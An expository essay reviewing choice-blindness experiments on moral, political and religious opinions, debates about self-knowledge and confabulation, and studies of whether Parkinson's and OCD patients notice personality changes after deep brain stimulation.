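In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a two-page survey on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

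The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper and glued it lightly over versions with the opposite meaning. When people folded the first page behind the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When they turned back to the first page, their marks were next to the reversed statements. Someone who had given a 2 to permitting the surveillance now seemed to have given a 2 to forbidding it.

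The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter first stated the position ("so you do agree that...").

People objected at once to 34 percent of the reversed principles and 49 percent of the reversed issues. They detected 47 percent of all the reversals, including the few they said afterwards they had noticed. That is far more than in the face experiment, but 69 percent of the participants still missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who objected nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

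The more extreme an answer was, the more likely people were to notice that it had been reversed. Even so, they missed 31 percent of the reversals of a 1 or a 9, which turned complete agreement into complete disagreement or vice versa. It is hard to tell how much strength of opinion explains this pattern, because reversing a 9 moves it eight points, while reversing a 6 moves it only two. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at detecting reversals.

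Three raters read transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the original answers, and judged what each person was arguing for. In at least one explanation, 53 percent of the participants defended the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed. People also tended to argue harder when the false answer was stronger (the correlation was 0.71), for example when they seemed to have marked a 9 rather than a 6.

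People can argue well for surveillance without believing in it much, since most have heard the case for both sides. The participants also had a decent reason to accept the false answers, since the marks were their own. Outside the experiment, someone who vaguely remembers disagreeing but sees her own mark showing that she agreed would almost always be right to trust the mark.

### Would they vote differently?

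Shortly before the 2010 Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried to change how people intended to vote (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They asked participants to mark their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then to rate 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as raising the tax on petrol. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a copy of the form with answers that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the original.

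The experimenters did this to 113 people, altering an average of 6.8 answers each and asking for reasons for about four. People corrected 22 percent of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter and the participant then added up which coalition the answers favoured. The total contradicted the original position of 92 percent of the participants, and all of these participants accepted the total as their own. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people who have accepted the individual answers have little reason to dispute the total.

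When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score. Among 47 people whose answers nobody had altered, it moved by 1.7 millimetres.

Hall and colleagues report that 48 percent of the people with altered answers were open to changing coalition, while the polls had put the figure at 10 percent at most. But the 48 percent includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after, and 6 percent who started undecided and then picked a side. The share of undecided voters in the sample was therefore nearly twice the polls' figure from the start. The rest were the 19 percent who went from a firm intention to being undecided and the 10 percent who switched sides. So about three in ten gave up a firm intention, at least for a few minutes, which is still a large share for such a simple manipulation.

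The result did not repeat in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had three trained magicians perform the trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires in the last week of the 2015 presidential race. People detected 40 percent of the alterations they were asked about, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their mind. At the Swedish rate, about five of them would have switched sides. Many said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the survey didn't cover what they really cared about.

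An online version, which 3,106 people finished, had the same outcome. Voting intentions changed for 5 percent of the people with altered answers and 3.9 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. But the online manipulation was weaker. The website moved answers only just past the midpoint, and participants read that a complex algorithm had matched them with the other candidate, which they had less reason to believe than a total they had helped add up.

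In the United States, the Lund team tried making people more moderate instead of moving them to the other side. During the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020, *Depolarizing American voters*) asked 122 people in and around New York whether Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump was more trustworthy, experienced, diplomatic and so on. The researchers secretly moved the most one-sided answers from 69 of these people towards the middle, then told nearly all 69 that they were mostly "open-minded".

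These people corrected 12 percent of the altered answers they discussed, and 94 percent of the group justified their supposed open-mindedness. One who had heavily favoured Trump now said he didn't really support either candidate. Yet when the group rated each candidate's competence, the gap between the ratings was as wide as it was among people whose answers hadn't been altered (53 points out of 100, against 48).

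An online version with 498 people produced more corrections, 41 percent, but over 70 percent of both Clinton and Trump supporters still justified the score. Again the alterations had no significant effect on which candidate people preferred overall. This was a poor test, because Strandberg and colleagues averaged everyone's preference on a single scale from Trump to Clinton. If both camps had moved towards the middle, the shifts would have partly cancelled out. The competence ratings in New York did not have this problem, and they suggest that people can accept a whole page of false opinions about two politicians without changing what they think of either. People were probably also more willing to justify the false score because it was a compliment, and fewer might have defended being "wishy-washy".

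In Sweden too, about half of the people whose voting intention didn't change explained this by their political identity or how they had voted in the past. Some were relieved to hear about the trick, including one who said, "I'm not a social democrat after all!"

### A week later

In these experiments, the researchers revealed the trick within minutes, so they could not test whether the false opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this over a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments with 372 people, most of them young adults, participants used a tablet to rate 12 policy proposals on a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the line.

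Half of the participants only had to read each answer aloud and confirm it, while the other half also had to explain it. All of them could press a button to change an answer, and they corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers told them about the false answers only after that last rating.

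The table shows how far people's answers had moved towards the false ones, in points out of 100. The figures are sums of estimates that Strandberg and colleagues calculated from both experiments together.

| Response to the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted it, only confirmed it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected it, gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
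| Corrected it, only confirmed it | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A week later, people who had accepted a false answer kept more than half of the shift. Of the accepted answers, 41 percent in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were still on the wrong side of the midpoint. Of the answers the tablet had not changed, 12 and 17 percent had crossed the midpoint. By contrast, the changes in taste for faces that Taya and colleagues measured did not last.

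However, participants' own responses determined which answers fell in the top two rows. They had been less sure of the answers they let pass than of the ones they corrected (58 against 77 out of 100 in the second experiment), and opinions people are less sure of may change anyway. It is safer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the tablet picked which to alter at random. On that comparison, the shift was 12.8 points in the first experiment and 12.1 in the second, falling to 4.6 and 7.3 a week later. A single false answer still had some effect after a week, but a much smaller one than the top row of the table suggests.

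The same caution applies to giving reasons, which seems to add about ten points at both times. People who had to explain their answers corrected about ten percentage points more of the false ones, perhaps because some of them looked for a reason and realised they didn't have one. The false answers they accepted may therefore have concerned weaker opinions. When all the altered answers are counted, giving reasons added only about three points in each experiment, which could be chance. This makes the claim that arguing for a false answer makes people believe it more less secure than the table suggests, but doesn't refute it, because including the corrected answers also dilutes any real effect.

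The time people spent on their explanations, which ranged from 36 seconds to over four minutes, did not predict how far their views moved after they accepted a false answer. If arguing is what changes people's minds, longer explanations might be expected to change them more. Among people who corrected the false answer, those who took longer did move further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues noticed that some of them began arguing for the false position before backing out, and suggest that even an abandoned argument may have an effect. Alternatively, people who took longer may have been less sure to begin with.

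### From "I said it" to "I think it"

To explain how a false mark on a tablet could become an opinion, Strandberg and colleagues rely on self-perception theory, Bem's idea that people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. Suppose a woman supports free homework help for all schoolchildren and rates the proposal at 75, but the tablet then shows her rating as 25. She knows she filled in the survey and has no reason to suspect the tablet, so she concludes that she must have had doubts. When asked why, she thinks of the cost, and of parents who could easily help their own children. When the question comes up again, she has some memory of her real view, some memory of having opposed the plan, and two new arguments against it, so she marks a 50.

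If people gave equal weight to their real answer and the false one, their new answer would fall halfway between the two. Strandberg and colleagues say they found roughly this a few minutes after the switch. They do not consider it irrational, since the woman has drawn a sensible conclusion from faked evidence.

The theory implies that she could report her own change of view backwards. Her support has fallen by 25 points, from 75 to 50, but if she believes that her first answer was 25, she will say that her support has risen by 25 points. The recall weight *w* is then (25 − 75) / (50 − 75) = 2, well outside the usual range. Strandberg and colleagues did not ask their participants to recall their first answers a week later, so nobody knows whether this happens.

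*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) compares two interpretations of choice blindness. Either people are wrong about their choice, or their choice has changed without their noticing and they report the new one correctly. Both may be true of the woman at different times. She is wrong about her view when she reads out the 25, but she may be reporting it correctly by the time she marks the 50.

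Experiments with faces offer some support for the idea that people infer what they like from what they think they chose. In the card-trick experiment where people later chose again, Johansson and colleagues also had them rate both faces immediately after explaining their choice. Normally, people rated the face they had chosen 1.49 points above the other. After a switch, they rated the face they had originally chosen 0.35 points below the other. The experimenters had decided at random which choices to switch, so the result avoids Chen and Risen's objection that a choice may only reveal a taste the person already had. But people who have just praised a face aloud may also give it a high rating to be consistent.

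In a more recent experiment from the Lund group, *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people chose between faces by moving a cursor to one of two face-down cards. In some rounds, the program swapped the faces while they were hidden. People accepted the wrong face 77 percent of the time, but this made no significant difference to which face they chose later. The result doesn't confirm the earlier finding, but it was too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Unlike in the earlier experiment, people picked their reason from a list instead of putting it into words, which might matter if arguing helps to change minds.

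In other rounds, the program pushed the cursor to the card that people had not aimed for, but showed them the face they had wanted. They denied choosing it 59 percent of the time, apparently because the cursor's movement had felt wrong. Later, the odds that people would choose a face they had wrongly disowned were 2.6 times lower. This fits self-perception theory well, since people turned against a face they had preferred after concluding that they had not picked it.

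### Mild opinions and deep convictions

Certainty protects people mainly by helping them notice the false answer. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, people were most likely to correct a false answer when their original answer was both extreme and confident, but confidence did not predict how far their answers moved later. In the second experiment, people who solved more of three short reasoning puzzles also corrected more false answers, but people who said they were politically engaged did not correct more.

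Whether people notice a change to their answers may depend more on the topic than on how interested they are in politics. In Argentina, government supporters were better than opponents at catching changes about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, which were central issues for supporters. Opponents were better at catching changes about government corruption, which was central for them. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to trick people about statements they agree with very strongly. In the moral survey in the park, however, people missed nearly a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Some of those answers may not have been convictions, since it is easy to mark a 9 on a survey that a stranger hands out in a park.

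McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, report three studies in which they reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. A substantial share of the participants defended the reversed answers. Their religious attitudes, measured afterwards, had moved toward the reversed answers by more than one standard deviation, which is a large effect for psychology. Religious people were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals. The effect evidently extends to opinions that people care about, though a believer can give a lower rating on a scale without changing their religious practice.

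The moral principles in the park survey are the closest these experiments come to testing values, and people immediately noticed only a third of the reversals. But the researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so they could not see whether the reversed principles lasted or affected what people did. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that future work could examine whether someone who argues for a false belief about their own values could become, for example, more altruistic or more patriotic.

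How the participants actually voted is also unknown. The Swedish researchers showed all of them how the trick worked before they left, as they should have with an election coming, and anyone who had changed sides in those few minutes had time to change back.

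## Do people fail to notice the switch, or notice and say nothing?

Choice-blindness researchers mostly count a switch as missed if the participant doesn't object to it. But a participant who notices that she is holding the wrong photograph may prefer not to make a fuss, just as diners sometimes eat the wrong dish without complaining. Psychologists call it covert detection when someone notices a switch but doesn't report it at the time. Someone who does this isn't blind to her choice. She isn't confabulating either, because she knows the reasons she gives are false.

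James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested in 2006, soon after the first card experiment, that some participants had noticed the mismatch but were unwilling to admit it to the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were completely surprised to learn of the trick. Their reply doesn't establish how many of the others had noticed.

### Photographs on a screen

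In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) designed two experiments to find cases where people noticed the switch but said nothing. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and pressed a key to pick the one in each pair they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. A few seconds after each choice, the computer showed them a single picture. In 16 of the 30 rounds, they then had to explain aloud why they had picked it, and in eight of those 16 it was the picture they had rejected.

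People objected to 56 percent of the switches when they happened. The researchers then explained the manipulation, gave everyone a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a different order, and asked which pairs the computer had switched. People identified 84 percent of the switches, including 115 of the 138 they had not objected to earlier. For the first switch, 10 of the 41 people (24 percent) objected at the time, but 31 (76 percent) identified it afterwards.

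Few of these answers can have been guesses, because about 90 percent of the pairs people picked out were correct, compared with the 27 percent expected from picking at random. The ten people who had never objected to anything identified 6.7 of their eight switches on average, about as many as everyone else.

The best evidence is what people said when the researchers asked, before revealing the trick, whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. Of the 34 people whose answers they recorded, 30 mentioned the switched pictures.

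Most of the people who objected only some of the time said they had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. One person spoke up at the sixth switch and explained that the earlier ones had left them in some doubt about which picture they had chosen, but that this time they were very sure. Nine of the ten who never objected had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them was visibly startled by the first two switches and said "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for choosing the picture.

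Grassi and colleagues conclude that up to 80 percent of their participants showed covert detection. They counted all 33 people who failed to object to at least one switch, including anyone who kept quiet about one and reported the other seven. They also counted doubt as detection. Someone who half suspects a switch but blames her own memory has noticed something, but she doesn't know that the picture is wrong.

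### Faces are harder to remember

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the Lund team had done, and its results were quite different.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 23 |
| Switches reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Reported switches identified afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unreported switches identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
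| Unswitched pairs wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

People later identified only 29 percent of the face switches they had not reported, which suggests that they had not noticed many of them. But they also identified only 53 percent of the switches they had objected to aloud a few minutes earlier, so failing to identify a switch afterwards doesn't prove that a person missed it.

A rough calculation can allow for this. Let *m* be the share of unreported switches that people noticed, *h* the chance that they later pick out a switch they noticed, and *g* the chance that they pick out one they didn't notice. Then

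share identified = m × h + (1 − m) × g

m = (share identified − g) / (h − g)

The reported switches give an estimate of *h*, and the wrongly picked pairs give an estimate of *g*. For the colour photographs, *m* is (0.833 − 0.033) / (0.865 − 0.033), or 0.96. For the faces, it is (0.294 − 0.087) / (0.527 − 0.087), or 0.47. On these figures, people silently noticed nearly all of the unreported photograph switches, but only about half of the unreported face switches.

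Both estimates may be too high. Someone who missed a switch could still work it out from the sheet. If she sees a lake next to a castle, knows that she would always pick the lake, and remembers talking about the castle, she can infer that the computer switched them. She might also limit her guesses to the 16 pairs she had to explain. If all the wrong picks in the face experiment came from those pairs, *g* would be 0.24 and *m* would fall to 0.19. But people probably remember an objection better if they made it aloud, which would make *m* too low.

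Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that participants noticed 65.5 percent of the switches they did not report. But two thirds of the unreported switches came from the photograph experiment, so a different mix of participants would have changed the estimate.

In the face experiment, only 11 of 20 people mentioned the switches when asked the open question, although 22 of the 23 participants had objected to at least one during the task. People who have noticed a switch, and even complained about it, may not think it worth mentioning when asked whether anything was special. This weakens the Lund team's evidence too, since their interviews began with a similar question.

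### What wider pupils can show

Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised or excited. In the photograph experiment, pupils were wider for switched pictures than for unswitched ones, by 0.65 on a standardised scale when people objected and by 0.53 when they only identified the switch later. When they did neither, the difference was 0.25, which was not significant, but there were only 16 usable trials of this kind.

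With faces, the differences in pupil size were 0.52 for switches people reported, 0.85 for those they identified later, and 0.53 for those they neither reported nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take the 0.53 as a sign that people noticed those switches too. But pupils could widen in response to a mismatch the person is unaware of. In an earlier study, the Lund group also found wider pupils during unreported switches and thought they might reflect mental effort.

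Wider pupils did not help to separate the switches people reported from those they didn't, as they should have if wider pupils indicated awareness. From pupil size alone, Grassi and colleagues could tell switched pictures from unswitched ones 66 percent of the time in the first experiment and 61 percent in the second. They could tell reported switches from unreported ones only 51 and 46 percent of the time, no better than chance. They would get this result if people noticed nearly every switch, but also if pupils react the same way whether or not people notice.

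People's pupils may also react during a switch because the picture they see is one they just rejected, and so is less appealing or less familiar. Researchers could check this by sometimes showing people the rejected picture and telling them it is the one they rejected.

### Screens and sleight of hand

Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks. Their participants faced eight switches instead of three, and the odds of objecting nearly doubled with each one. At the first switch, 24 percent objected, which is closer to the Lund team's 13 percent than the overall rate is. The 76 percent who later identified the first switch had seen seven more by then, which gave them good reason to think back.

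In the first card experiment, only one of 118 people reported noticing a switch when asked afterwards an open question about anything odd, while 30 of 34 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the switches. Participants in the card experiment may have been more reluctant to speak, because complaining to someone across a table can sound like an accusation. But they could have avoided accusing anyone by blaming themselves, as people did in the moral survey in the park.

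Strandberg and colleagues suggest another reason why their American voters corrected far fewer altered answers on paper than on a computer: people are used to computers malfunctioning, but not to paper forms changing their answers. Grassi and colleagues also allow that a good trick may persuade people that the false choice was theirs. In that case, they have been fooled and are not keeping quiet about a switch they noticed.

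If people had noticed the switch and merely kept quiet, it would also be hard to explain why their political opinions were still closer to the false answers a week later. Someone who knows an answer isn't hers has no obvious reason to move towards it.

### An interview before the second look

People who miss a switch may have lost the memory of their choice, or they may have the memory and not use it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson’s findings?*, repeated the card experiment with 30 students, using the Lund team's photographs. The design allowed for three switches per student. After two, the experimenter handed over the card and asked why the student had chosen it. After the third, the experimenter left the card face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over.

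Students imagined themselves back at the moment of choosing, hearing the question again and seeing both faces. They then described what they looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer avoided asking why they had made their choice. The students' accounts averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations.

Students detected 20 of 25 switches (80 percent) after the interview and 16 of 48 (33 percent) without it. Only 8 of the 20 detections came when the student turned over the card. The other 12 came at the end, when the experimenter explained the trick and students tried to say which pictures were false. The long interview made one picture stand out, and some students identified it as the one "when you asked me a lot of questions".

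Immediate objections avoid this problem, and the interview seems to have raised their rate too, from 10 to 32 percent. But the interviewer knew which cards were false and may have hinted at this through manner or tone. Petitmengin and colleagues say they checked the interviews for hints about the faces, and that in the original experiment, too, one person both switched the cards and asked the questions.

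It is still surprising that people noticed the switch more often after half an hour than after two seconds. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people who are asked why they made a choice usually comment on the photograph in front of them without recalling how they chose. If so, they miss the switch because they don't compare what they remember with what they see. They have neither forgotten their choice nor noticed the switch and kept quiet. A less interesting possibility is that picturing a face for half an hour fixes it in memory.

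Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' detailed accounts of how they had chosen were reliable. That conclusion is too strong, because remembering which face one chose is different from knowing what caused the choice. The stocking shoppers knew which pair they had picked, but not why. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest testing part of these accounts by comparing where people say they looked with recordings of their eye movements.

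### Less confident, but not objecting

In their online survey before the Argentine election, Rieznik and colleagues looked for signs in people's confidence ratings that they had detected changes to their answers. The website showed people four of their answers, two of which it had moved just across the midpoint. People rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and were then asked whether they wanted to change it.

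Of the 816 people who asked to change neither of the altered answers, 60 percent were less confident in both altered answers than in both unaltered ones, compared with the roughly one in six expected by chance. Part of the reason is that the altered answers were always mild, and people tend to be less sure of mild opinions. But when Rieznik and colleagues compared them with unaltered answers of similar strength, average confidence in the altered answers was still lower (74.2 against 80.4).

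Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors the explanations people give themselves. There are simpler explanations. The study counted a detection only when someone wanted to change the answer, so a person who noticed but didn't bother to correct it would count as having missed it. Someone else might have forgotten her first answer, read that she was slightly against a policy, and felt that this wasn't quite right because she was for it. She would be comparing the false answer with her present attitude, not her first answer. If so, the false answer had not yet replaced her attitude, even though she let it stand.

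### Ignorant of what?

Even if some people do miss the switch, it is unclear what they don't know. A woman who defends the wrong photograph may be mistaken about which face she prefers, may never have had much of a preference, or may have forgotten which face she pointed to. Vogel, a member of the Lund group, writes that very little is known about the mechanisms of choice blindness, which has left philosophers room to disagree.

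Some think failing to notice the switch shows real ignorance of oneself. The philosopher John Doris, in the National Humanities Center's *Do You Know what You're Doing?* (2009), uses the card experiment to question whether people can trust their conviction that they know what they are doing. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues more generally that people learn their own attitudes the same way they learn other people's, by interpreting evidence. They just have more evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech and mental images.

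Carruthers argues mainly from essay experiments like Bem and McConnell's. He thinks the writers have not changed their minds. They feel bad about what they seem to have done freely, try out possible answers to the questionnaire, and choose the one that makes them feel better. When the questionnaire first asks how important the topic is, people call it unimportant and then report their old opinion unchanged. Carruthers says that if writers who give a new opinion could see their real belief directly, they would know their answer was a lie and would feel worse.

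According to Peters (2017), people in such studies don't feel that they are interpreting anything because they don't realise they are confabulating. Knowledge that comes from interpretation can therefore feel direct, so the feeling of simply knowing what one thinks is poor evidence that one does.

Carruthers's account of the essay writers depends on his claim that a question is unlikely to create a new belief. That claim seems hasty, because people often make up their minds when someone asks. One reply published with his paper argues that people can make mistakes about themselves and still know themselves better than they know others. Traditional philosophers have always accepted that self-deception happens. The mistakes would support Carruthers only if people made them about as often as they make mistakes about someone else.

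Many philosophers accept that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes know their thoughts directly. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled account of when each happens. One possibility, suggested by Petitmengin and colleagues' interviews, is that people use their memory when a question leads them back to it, and otherwise explain whatever is in front of them. Carruthers could answer that a remembered image is just more evidence to interpret.

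In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Keeling argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by giving their reasons for them. She takes this to suggest that people do have a distinctive way of knowing why they hold their attitudes. It would be odd for people to feel such an obligation if they could hardly ever meet it. But this supports only the claim that people can usually know their reasons, and a particular explanation may still be false.

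Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also resist the charge of self-ignorance, favouring the view that in at least some experiments, especially those on moral and political views, people's choices really have changed. If a shopper says she prefers the cinnamon-apple jam and gives sensible reasons, they see no good reason to overrule her just because she chose grapefruit a minute earlier. They also point out that people's later choices and opinions tend to move towards the ones falsely attributed to them.

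On this interpretation, the shopper knows what she prefers now, but her account of the past is still wrong. When people say "I chose her because she smiled" about a woman they didn't choose, the statement is false even if they have since come to prefer her. Someone whose preference has changed without her knowing is no more reliable about changes in herself than someone who is wrong about what she prefers.

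Grassi and colleagues think that many people knowingly change their minds because they don't care much and find the other picture acceptable. They note that people objected less often when they had been unsure of their choice, but that confidence was not reliably linked to whether they identified the switch later. They infer that unsure people noticed the switches too. In the photograph experiment, though, the link between confidence and later identification just missed significance (p = 0.06), so that result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

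The Lund team itself doubts that most preferences are firm. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) joke that people's preferences are stable when the choice is between cake and death. A person with no settled preference between two faces has little to be ignorant of. In *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, Davies (2015) finds this explanation plausible for trivial choices such as desserts, but less so for moral ones.

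Even for faces, weak preferences can't be the whole explanation, because people who chose again after an unswitched round nearly always picked the same face. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation either, because some people gave their real reason while holding the wrong photograph. After an undetected switch, people went back to their original face a little less than half the time. They should have gone back to it nearly always if they had merely forgotten which face they pointed to, and hardly ever if they had all come to prefer the other one. It looks more like some people had changed their preference and others had not. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to ask each person straight after a missed switch which face they like better now and, separately, which one they remember pointing to.

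## Do patients notice when treatment or illness changes their personality?

Brain disease and its treatments can change a person much more than a switched photograph does, sometimes for years, and the patient's family is often there to see it. When patient and family disagree about whether the patient has changed, sometimes the family is wrong.

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger, and causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. When drugs no longer control these symptoms, doctors may offer deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which electrodes implanted in the brain continuously deliver an electric current. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, explain that the circuits for movement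 run alongside others for emotion and self-control, so a current meant for the movement circuits may spread to the others.

Doctors can adjust the current from outside the body. In Brisbane, a retired scientist became irritable and self-important after his doctors raised the current. He tried to buy the artwork on the hospital's walls and to give the nurses cash. He recovered when the doctors lowered it.

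He was one of ten patients, from a group of 91, who later described such episodes in interviews, as did their spouses. A psychiatrist had picked them because he thought stimulation had disturbed their behaviour, so their stories can't show how common such episodes are. They differed widely in what they had noticed. The scientist had sensed he was not behaving like himself. A retired government official, who had started betting on sport and had bought a sports car in an online auction, attributed his urges to boredom and his own free will, and did not want the stimulation reduced. Another man, whom the police had arrested during a manic episode, said he bought his grandchildren so many presents because he had grown up with nothing. That may well have been his motive, but it can't explain why he would spend more after the operation than before.

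### Interviews before and after surgery

For *He's Back so I'm Not Alone* (2020), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues recruited 11 Parkinson's patients in and around Melbourne, each with a caregiver, usually a spouse. They interviewed patient and caregiver separately, shortly before the operation and about nine months after it. Nine pairs completed both rounds.

Patients and caregivers mostly described the same changes. Five of the nine patients had become angrier or more irritable, four were happier or more light-hearted, three were more impulsive or impatient, and three were more withdrawn. The pairs disagreed more about the cause. One patient blamed DBS for his outbursts because they had started abruptly, while his Parkinson's symptoms had always taken months to develop. His caregiver thought the disease could be causing them, since she knew another placid man with Parkinson's who had changed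 in the same way.

In three cases, caregivers' comments suggested that the patient had limited insight, one during a brief episode brought on by stimulation and two alongside a general decline in their thinking. One caregiver described a patient who talked nonstop and phoned people to say he would collect them in ten minutes, until the neurologist changed the settings. Caregivers were relieved when such episodes ended, but one said the patient had found their end terrible, like coming off a drug, because he had felt great. He did not mention the episode in his own interview, and Thomson and colleagues could not tell whether he had forgotten it, had never seen anything odd in it, or was ashamed.

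The interviews before surgery could be compared with what patients said afterward. One patient had noticed a change, at least in hindsight. Before surgery, the patient had described chairing a committee and being happy to sit back while the others made the decisions. After surgery, the patient told of a committee of 12 in which everyone else said no and the patient said yes, and seemed embarrassed about it.

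Patients found it easy to describe changes in their temper or habits. But when the interviewer asked whether they still felt like themselves, they hesitated, and most said yes. Caregivers could be just as inconsistent. One first said that deep brain stimulation (DBS) hadn't changed the patient's personality, then talked about his new assertiveness, and finally conceded that there had been a slight personality change. A doctor who asks only whether a patient is still the same person will therefore miss changes that the patient would readily describe if asked more specifically.

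In a study by Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015), a high proportion of patients and caregivers perceived personality changes after deep brain stimulation, but standard questionnaires did not adequately reflect the changes patients described. The questionnaires may have been too insensitive or covered the wrong things. Patients and caregivers may also have perceived changes because they expected brain surgery to cause them.

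### The old me and the new me

Many patients who do notice a change see it as a return to normal. Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023), in *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains*, interviewed 21 people before deep brain stimulation (DBS) surgery and about six months after it. Eight had Parkinson's disease, eight had other movement disorders, and five had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes unwanted thoughts and repeated rituals.

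Seventeen of the 21 patients described improvements in their personality, such as being more open or more confident, but only ten thought their sense of who they were had changed. Six of these ten said they had gone back to who they were before the illness, and two said they were on their way there. Only one described becoming someone new, saying that each reprogramming of the device produced "another new me". One patient with Tourette's syndrome was among the 11 who saw no change in their identity, though the patient's parent had said, approvingly, that it was like the patient was not the same person.

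In OCD, doctors use deep brain stimulation to change how patients think and feel, so a change in personality may be part of getting better. Merner and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which some OCD patients felt less anxious and more themselves after treatment, while others became irritable or developed an unwanted preoccupation with sex. One woman in Merner and colleagues' own study couldn't say whether she had gone back to being herself, because she couldn't remember herself without OCD.

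Some patients feel that they have lost themselves. In *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease one to six years after surgery. Of the 13 who felt the disease had intruded on their lives, eight described feeling estranged from themselves after the operation, at least at times. The other four patients had made their peace with the disease, and none of them described this estrangement. One woman, who had become manic and impulsive, said she was not the person who had gone into surgery. Her children told her they didn't recognise her.

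Another woman set out on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. She said she had known that she wasn't herself, and why, because the clinic had turned up the current that day. She contrasted this with Parkinson's drugs, which "creep up on you". Like the voters who knew there had been an election, she could attribute the change to a specific event. In Brisbane, too, patients and spouses who saw behaviour change soon after an adjustment were more likely to regard the new behaviour as foreign to the patient.

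### Does DBS really change personality?

Gilbert has since become a leading critic of the idea that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. According to Merner and colleagues, Gilbert's group argues that there is too little evidence to support or refute the claim, and that philosophers' worries go beyond what the research supports. The 17 interviews don't contradict this. They all took place after surgery, so they relied on patients' memories of their earlier selves. Gilbert and colleagues also argued that DBS alone does not directly cause the estrangement. Patients may also change because they are suddenly well after years of illness, or because an earlier psychiatric problem or a marriage that was already difficult has got worse.

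Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research on Parkinson's patients and found little evidence that broad personality traits change after deep brain stimulation. But there had been only one randomised trial, most studies were too small to detect anything but a large effect, and the disease and its drugs also affect personality. Doctors often reduce the drugs after a successful operation, and the reduction can itself leave patients apathetic.

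Most of these studies also relied entirely on patients' descriptions of themselves. That is reasonable for measuring how patients feel, but it can't rule out changes that patients don't notice. A patient who becomes domineering without realising it will give the same answers before and after, and the researchers will count her as unchanged.

A more recent study at a large American hospital avoided some of these problems. Before surgery, 52 Parkinson's patients each named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their care partners then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the patient showed each one, before the operation and six and 12 months after it. On average, both patients' and partners' ratings rose, and the two tended to move together. Most individual scores stayed the same or went up.

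Patients and partners gave each rating at the time, so they didn't have to remember an earlier state, and their agreement makes it less likely that the patients were deluding themselves. But there was no comparison group, and both had good reason to hope the operation had worked. The ratings also covered only three good qualities per patient, so they could miss a new problem, such as gambling, in someone who kept the kindness and sense of humour he had feared losing.

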